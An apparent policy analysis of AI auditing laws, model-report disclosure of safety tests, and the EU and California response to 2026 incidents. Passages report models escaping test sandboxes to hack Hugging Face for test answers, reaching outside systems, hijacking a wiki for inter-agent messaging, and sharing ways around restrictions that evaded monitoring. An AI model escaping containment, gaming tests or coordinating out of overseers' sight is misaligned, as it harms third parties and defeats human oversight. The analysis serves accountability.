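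The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must exist by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft covered only audits that a statute required. The final definition is broader, so a developer that voluntarily paid for an audit of its SB 53 compliance would apparently need a registered auditor.

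Registered auditors must tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. They must also keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years. This could make it difficult to audit a developer for both states at once, because Illinois lets the developer forbid the auditor from copying or keeping materials.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a separate California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent audits of child safety. Among the three states' frontier AI laws, only the Illinois Act requires an audit, and the first audits under it will begin before California's register has to open.

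### Can a paid auditor be independent?

The most obvious objection to the Illinois audit is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the findings. These rules prevent the most direct conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient, and the Act doesn't limit how many years in a row a company can use the same firm.

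AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules. Auditors may not review their own work, so a firm that helped design a company's biology tests could not later audit them. A firm also may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after finishing. This is a significant weakness because AI companies hire many of the field's experts.

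A state could go further and choose the auditor itself. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and a similar levy could pay for audits, so the auditor would no longer depend on the company for its next contract.

Another worry is a shortage of qualified firms. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor that advises compliance staff, wrote before the Illinois bill became law that the necessary audit industry did not yet exist at scale. An auditor needs to know how to trace a decision through a company's records and how AI safety tests work, and few people have experience with both. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because people who recently ran safety tests at a company can't audit its work.

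The Illinois Act covers only a handful of companies, so the state may need fewer than ten audits a year, and firms have until 2028 to prepare. Accounting firms could hire or contract AI specialists, which the Act allows. California has made it easier for accounting firms to enter the field by accepting their existing professional rules in place of some of its own.

The lack of a settled standard may be harder to fix. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These cover how to gather evidence and document a conclusion, but not how many discarded runs are too many or when a change to a model requires a new test. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same three missing runs were a material deviation. The Act doesn't direct anyone to write a more specific standard.

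California's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, may fill part of this gap. Auditors could also borrow from the reporting criteria that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for benchmarks. Waiting for a complete standard before starting audits would have a drawback, since auditors learn what a standard needs to cover partly by doing audits. The first reports from Illinois will probably be uneven, and the auditors' descriptions of their methods should be more useful to readers than the words "substantially complied".

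Liability could make auditors more careful. In California, an auditor that breaks the rules of AB 1405 can lose the registration it needs to sell covered audits in the state. The agency can also refer the case to the Attorney General. The Illinois Act penalizes only large developers for bad reporting, so an auditor that signs a careless report faces no penalty under the Act itself, though it might under other laws.

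### A proposal for auditors inside companies

A bill proposed in December 2026, reportedly called the Assure Act, would place auditors inside large AI companies. It is not law. In his September order, Governor Newsom had asked California officials to consider a similar idea.

An auditor working on site could watch tests as they happened. In the biology example, the auditor could write down the 50% threshold before anyone knew the score and count all nine runs as staff started them. The evidence would then no longer depend on which logs the company had kept. The auditor could also raise a problem while there was still time to rerun the test or add safeguards before release. The Illinois Act, however, does not require an audit before each release.

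The main danger is that auditors who work alongside the same people every day may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating auditors regularly and paying them from a public fund would help. They would also need to be free to report what they saw to the state, not only to the company.

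## What published model reports disclose about testing

The first audits in Illinois are not due until 2028, so for now the public depends mostly on developers' own model reports. Several groups of researchers have checked these reports and found that developers usually publish their test results but reveal much less about how they got them.

### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator measures whether a company discloses a particular fact about how it builds, tests or distributes its main model. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

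The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. These totals are a poor guide to how well a company reports its safety tests, because many indicators cover other matters, including 34 on data, computing power and other inputs to training.

Companies reported a wide range of evaluations but often gave too little information about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This overlap matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

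The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

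Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to disclosures about things like usage policies, so the higher scores aren't evidence that signatories report their tests better.

Two other projects found similar gaps in benchmark results and open-weight models. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a website that collects published benchmark results, shows that 78% of them lack at least one relevant set-up detail. The most common omission, at 77%, is the limit on the model's output length. Such a limit can lower a score, as small token budgets did in some of AISI's experiments. The website covers all kinds of benchmarks, so the figures may differ for safety tests.

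*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related words in the model cards of downloadable models. The count depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. The safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the model was tested. Word counts measure only how much a developer writes about safety, so a card that mentions red-teaming many times may not describe any tests.

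### Three reports on one virology test

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, is the most detailed study of how developers report tests for dangerous capabilities. It uses STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, to score how three reports from spring 2025 describe their chemical and biological benchmarks. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the scores were final.

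At least one report fully satisfied each of eight of the 23 criteria. Reports only partly satisfied another eight, and none satisfied the remaining seven. Reports satisfied fewer criteria for any single benchmark. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for a single benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

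All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the test.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published | April 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| Answer format | Pick one answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick one answer |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
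| Scores of human experts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample question | No | No | No |
| Full description of elicitation | No | No | No |

An easier answer format apparently hid o3's improvement in virology over an earlier model, o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% in that format. When SecureBio later made them pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI released the o3 report.

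Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published work. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favors the model, because the experts had to pick every correct answer while the model had to pick only one.

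Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or complex planning. The small number of questions also makes scores imprecise. A score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points in either direction.

The researchers chose three reports that were unusually detailed for their time and looked only at benchmarks in one area of risk, so the study cannot show how well the whole industry reports its tests. They had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. STREAM came out in August 2025, after all three reports, so the companies could not have used it as a checklist.

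### Reports from late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for powerful new models in September 2026. The table compares some of what they reported, mainly about cybersecurity. It draws on Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion on cyber capabilities | Strongest of any model Anthropic has released | First OpenAI model at the "Critical" level of its framework |
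| Versions | Both models compared with Mythos 5; Mythos 5.1 also compared with Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra, with a log of changes to the card |
| Use of ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems | To measure cyber capabilities | Includes a check on whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, or planted bait |
| Outside testers named | METR | AISI and Apollo Research, both on alignment |

The two main conclusions are hard to compare because Anthropic ranks its models against its earlier ones, while OpenAI uses a level it defined itself. Even the same benchmark can measure different things. ExploitGym normally measures how good a model is at hacking, but the honeypot check uses it to measure whether the model obeys a restriction.

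OpenAI's card includes a useful log of changes. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Without that note, a reader who saw different scores in October might have thought the model had changed.

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that OpenAI used to judge whether the model had reached a risk level from those it ran only for information, so readers can see which scores could have affected the decision about safeguards.

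*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several of the exploratory tests. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI says it used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because the results are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. No company in the Transparency Index had adequately addressed this overlap between training and test data. But 21 results is a small sample, so each one makes up almost 5% of the total.

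Some of the best information about how the biology tests went comes from an outside tester. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of its access:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access to the model.
- 30 October: it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it received updated versions that were candidates for release.
- 13 November: it delivered its final report, four days before the launch.

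The testers had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and only a week with the release candidates. The EU Code's guideline for most evaluations is at least 20 business days.

SecureBio also explains that the versions it tested used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards. Another lacked the separate classifiers that OpenAI uses to catch dangerous biology requests, so that testers could see whether the model itself would refuse.

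SecureBio found that an early version of OpenAI's model without the classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. It told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all the production safeguards had always refused these requests, so if SecureBio had tested only those, it would have reported a 100% refusal rate and missed the early version's weakness. Readers can therefore learn little from a published refusal rate unless they know which safeguards were on during the test.

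### Did SB 53 change what companies publish?

Nobody seems to have used the same method to score model reports from before and after January 2026. The latest Transparency Index appeared in December 2025, and Reed and colleagues studied reports from the previous spring. The available evidence suggests that the largest developers' existing habits have probably influenced their test reports more than SB 53 has.

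Major AI developers were already publishing model reports before SB 53 took effect. For example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, appeared three weeks earlier. In SB 53, California's Legislature acknowledged that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset about compliance with safety rules, quotes this passage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

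SB 53 also cannot directly explain details that it does not require, such as the number of runs in OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex or the format of the virology test. OpenAI let o3 pick a single answer in 2025, but its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a "multi-select" virology test. SecureBio's advice is a more likely reason for the change than SB 53, which does not regulate answer formats.

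Anthropic also publishes more than the law requires about its internal use of its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from that use and describes in detail how the company monitors it. SB 53 would let Anthropic send California only a confidential summary of such an assessment.

The law doesn't seem to have made companies' reports much more alike. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic disclosed enough to score on every indicator where OpenAI did, except two on bug bounties and data retention. In *GPT-5.6*, a 2026 review of an OpenAI card, the blogger Mowshowitz still found that the card lacked much of what Anthropic includes. The review is one reader's opinion and covers more than safety tests, but it also suggests that the companies' reports still differ.

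SB 53 could have more effect on companies that used to publish little or nothing. According to Reed and colleagues, in spring 2025 some developers had not released a report for their flagship model, and others had reported too little about their chemical and biological tests to be scored. A developer covered by the law now violates it by releasing a new frontier model without a report. The ban on misleading statements may also encourage companies to explain scores that readers could misunderstand.

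A good way to test SB 53's effect would be to apply STREAM to reports from the same companies in 2025 and 2026, and compare them with reports from developers that the law does not cover. Even then, the law's effect would be hard to separate from other influences. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed even before California acted. Rishi Bommasani, who works on the Index and was a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's practical impact would depend heavily on how the state implemented and enforced it.

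### Which omissions have a good reason?

Developers may have good reasons to keep some details of their tests private. First, information that helps outsiders hold a company to account can also help people who want to cause harm, a problem Brundage and colleagues call the "transparency-security trade-off." For example, a test question about making a pathogen more dangerous could give away useful information. Second, if a company publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers in training, which contaminates the test. Third, companies have trade secrets to protect, since a technique that gets better work out of a model in a safety test could also improve a commercial product.

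Reed and colleagues suggest versions of all three reasons for the gaps they found, but they are guessing at the companies' motives. These reasons justify some omissions much better than others.

| Omitted detail | Hazardous content | Test contamination | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions and transcripts | Often, but redaction can help | Yes for a whole test, hardly for one example | Seldom |
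| Exact prompts and tools | Sometimes | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Number of attempts per question | No | No | Weak |
| Total runs and dropped runs | No | No | Weak |
| Model version and active safeguards | Seldom | No | Sometimes, for unreleased versions |
| Time that testers had | No | No | Weak |
| Score that would trigger safeguards | Seldom | No | Seldom |

The case for secrecy is clearest for sample questions, but developers can still publish some with the sensitive parts removed. OpenAI did this in 2024 with examples from a study of biological threats. Anthropic could have published one of its 33 questions without naming a pathogen and kept the rest private.

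Elicitation methods are harder to disclose, because detailed instructions for getting dangerous answers out of a model might help an attacker, and parts of them may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish as much as they safely can and give the full details to an independent third party, which could publicly confirm that the work followed best practice. STREAM gives credit for this confirmation when a company withholds details for security reasons.

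None of the three reasons seems to justify leaving out the number of runs. If the developer in the invented biology example wrote "we ran the test nine times and dropped three runs because the search tool crashed", an attacker would learn nothing useful and no test question would leak. A competitor might learn roughly how much effort the developer puts into testing, but that is a weak reason to withhold a fact that could change how readers interpret the score.

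## The test incidents of 2026 and the AI Office's first information requests

A developer can leave discarded runs out of its published report, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand the records of those runs. In the two weeks before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during safety tests. These incidents were an early trial of the EU's and California's incident-reporting rules, and they have influenced what the AI Office has since asked developers.

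### Two failures during safety tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had relaxed their safety restrictions for the test and meant to keep them in a sealed environment. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. MLex's *OpenAI says model hacked Hugging Face in 'unprecedented' cyber-testing incident* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model among those tested. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI did not notice it for days.

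OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. According to TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), Anthropic found six runs in which models had gained access to the live systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The cause, more mundane than at OpenAI, was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that helped with the tests. It left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they were isolated.

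Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The EU Code's minimum is five random transcripts for each evaluation, and a sample that size would have had about a 0.02% chance of including one of the six. To have a 95% chance of finding one, a reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs. Anthropic found the six by searching the whole set, which it did only after another company's failure became public.

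### How regulators and the public found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face then published a detailed report, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Anthropic told the affected organisations about its own incidents on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

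Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the OpenAI incident. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ARY News.

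The officials are the better source on what the Commission knew. They had an interest in seeming well informed, but they spoke about both companies, and either could have contradicted them. Euractiv, which published *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. However, the officials gave no dates. "Before they become public" presumably means before OpenAI's statement of 21 July, not before Hugging Face's notice of 16 July.

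Benifei's complaint still makes sense from outside the Commission. Members of Parliament and the public did learn of the incident from the companies, and the Commission seems to have made no public comment in the ten days after OpenAI's statement. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a statement by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called this "silence". It also noted that a second account of the incident exists only because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. The Commission depended on OpenAI to identify whose models they were, whether it heard from OpenAI privately or publicly.

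### The EU's reporting deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets four deadlines for the first report, depending on what the model's involvement led to.

| Consequence | Deadline | Did the summer incidents fit? |
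|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Apparently not |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days | Yes, if the breaches were serious enough |
| A death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days | Possibly, depending on the damage and the data exposed |

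The company must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused one of these consequences. The first report must describe what the company knows about the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and its own response. It must also include an analysis of the root cause, including any failure of safeguards. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

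The five-day category fits both summer incidents best. It is also where the Code goes further than the Act, whose own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that a hack without serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights was not reportable at all. (TechTimes applies a 15-day limit from Article 73 of the Act, but that article concerns high-risk AI systems.)

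It is hard to tell from public information whether either company met the deadline. The five days start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. Anthropic must have known by 27 July, when it told the affected organisations, so its report was due by 1 August at the latest. Anthropic had informally briefed the Commission by then, but that is not the written report the Code describes. Whether OpenAI met the deadline depends on when it realised that its models were responsible.

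Counting the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident is fair to a company that learns late through no fault of its own, but it also gives more time to one that monitors its tests badly. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it only in July. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, draws on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference on 5 August. According to the analysis, OpenAI's monitoring system missed the models' behaviour, and the first useful clue came from an outage caused by unusually heavy traffic.

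Two further cases show how unclear the reporting threshold is. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm, so the case doesn't clearly fit any of the Code's categories. OpenAI filed a report anyway. A Commission spokesperson refused to say when it arrived. Outsiders would need that date to judge whether the report was late.

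In the second case, known as the RubyGems incident, OpenAI filed no formal report. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. The article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have had sound reasons for reporting the hijacked wiki but not the RubyGems incident, but there is no published rule that outsiders can use to check those reasons.

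### Does the AI Act reach unreleased models?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes that this exclusion probably put the Hugging Face hack outside the reporting duty. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the same view of the Act in general. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that the drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

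The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports Scannell, since it excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, Article 55 does not yet apply to an unreleased model.

The Commission disagrees, at least about escapes. One of its officials said anonymously that it would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that it could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. Article 2(8) excludes testing done before release, with no exception for tests that go wrong. It does make an exception for "testing in real world conditions", by which the Act means planned trials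 outside the laboratory.

Two other arguments have more support in the text. One is that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that OpenAI already offered it in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents involving it. The Next Web reports OpenAI's answer that an internal research model was chiefly responsible. The test logs should help to establish how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed. In Anthropic's case, TechTimes names Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 as well as a research model, and the AI Office would need to know whether each was on the market on the day of its test.

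The other argument relies on a separate part of Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act did not apply to anything that happened before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to be this argument. A company could reply that the duty covers the development only of models that it eventually releases, not of a research model it never sells.

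The Commission therefore has a reasonable case when a released model took part, but a much weaker one when only unreleased models did. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) also argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Such a rule makes the duty to report depend too much on chance. If OpenAI had left GPT-5.6 Sol out of the test, the damage to Hugging Face might have been the same, but the duty to report it would have been much more doubtful.

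The Code partly gets around the problem because signatories promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have promised more than the Act requires of them, but a company that breaks the Code has not necessarily broken the Act.

Küsters calls the gap structural, because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release. He recommends that the Commission clarify, through the Code or through guidance on Article 55, how companies should report incidents from such tests. He also points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

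### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 avoids the EU's problem with unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by its training. A model can therefore cause a "critical safety incident" before anyone outside the company has used it. Developers must report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

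The difficulty is the definition, which has four limbs.

| Kind of incident | What seems to have been missing in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Any death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Damage on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
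| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Any death or injury |
| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably the deception |

OpenAI lost control of its models in the everyday sense, but the third limb can be met only if someone is hurt, however many companies a model breaks into.

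Pho reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold. That is clearly right for the first three parts, but the fourth is debatable. Küsters writes that copies of OpenAI's model used an internal software tool as a shared message board, where they posted ways around their restrictions. OpenAI removed the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. This looks a lot like subverting a developer's controls. The exception for tests might not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

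The law also requires that the model used "deceptive techniques", and the evidence for that is thin. According to the conference talk, the models had not mainly been hiding what they did. Some of their written reasoning seems to have acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, and OpenAI missed this because it could not pick out such passages among millions of logs. A model that breaks the rules openly isn't obviously deceiving anyone. The case that Anthropic's models were deceptive is weaker still, because they had been told that they were in an isolated environment.

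Senator Wiener blames the narrow scope on Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, according to Pho. The vetoed bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face hack would have fit that definition much better, though lawyers could still have argued about whether it had demonstrably increased the risk.

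Other California laws may still apply. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". A lawsuit could make test records public, but that would happen years after an incident report would have reached Cal OES.

### What the AI Office can now demand

The European Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Four articles of the Act set out the main powers. The last column applies them to the invented biology test, assuming the developer reported the 38% and left out the 57%.

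| Article | Power | Use in the biology example |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documentation the Act requires, and any other information needed to assess compliance | Ask for the logs of all nine runs and the date on which the developer set its threshold |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an interface or to the source code | Put the 200 questions to the model with a search tool and ten attempts each |
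| 93 | Request corrective measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Require safeguards before the developer continues to sell the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Penalise the developer if it answered that there had been no second test |

Article 91 is the most useful of these for finding out how a developer ran a test, because it lets the AI Office ask directly about discarded runs. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The AI Office can't obtain logs that a company has deleted, but it could ask why they are gone.

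The later powers have conditions. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model only when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if such an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A company can also offer binding commitments, which may lead the Commission to take no further action.

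A new evaluation could show that the biology model can score 57%, but the AI Office would also need the records to establish that the developer misreported its results.

Under the AI Act, a model provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The fines of up to 7% of turnover that ARY News mentions are for prohibited uses of AI, not for breaches of model providers' duties.

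The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, ignores a request, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a corrective measure. It can also fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This last ground may matter most for safety tests, because the AI Office only has to prove that the developer described a test wrongly, not that the test itself was bad.

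The summer incidents took place before 2 August, and it is unclear whether the Commission can fine companies for conduct before that date. TechTimes writes that the Commission can enforce the duties back to August 2025, when they began to apply. A company would probably object that nobody could fine it for a breach at the time. The Commission would have an easier case against a failure that continued into August, such as weak containment that the company hadn't fixed.

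The AI Office also has to find enough people to do this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 additional people as ready to start monitoring companies. Soares reports more precisely that the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

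### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

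Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv two days later. She would not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission had left out others because it had already been in close contact with them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

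Virkkunen described questions on three subjects:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- **External evaluation:** how much access companies give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring:** how companies watch the use of a model after its release.

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

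The second subject is the most relevant to how companies run their tests. The AI Office can check the companies' answers about access against what evaluators tell it. The public descriptions of the requests do not mention attempts, discarded runs or thresholds. Neither the questions nor the replies are public, so the AI Office may have asked about these too.

The word "simple" in the title may refer to the stage of the procedure. Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply.

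The evidence on whether the incidents prompted the August requests is mixed. Euractiv noted that the requests came only weeks after the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen later told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A regulator that had just read about Hugging Face would naturally ask this. But the requests also covered copyright and went to companies that had reported no escapes. The AI Office had spent a year preparing for its powers to begin and would probably have sent some requests that month anyway.

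### Closer questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

Reports from October link the requests to the incidents much more clearly. On 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) also connected the requests to the attacks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, the companies had already voluntarily handed over some documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

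Some of the October coverage may describe the August requests rather than new ones. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the same three subjects as in August and did not name any company. Stanciuc, writing in December, dates the requests about the breaches to October and adds that the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

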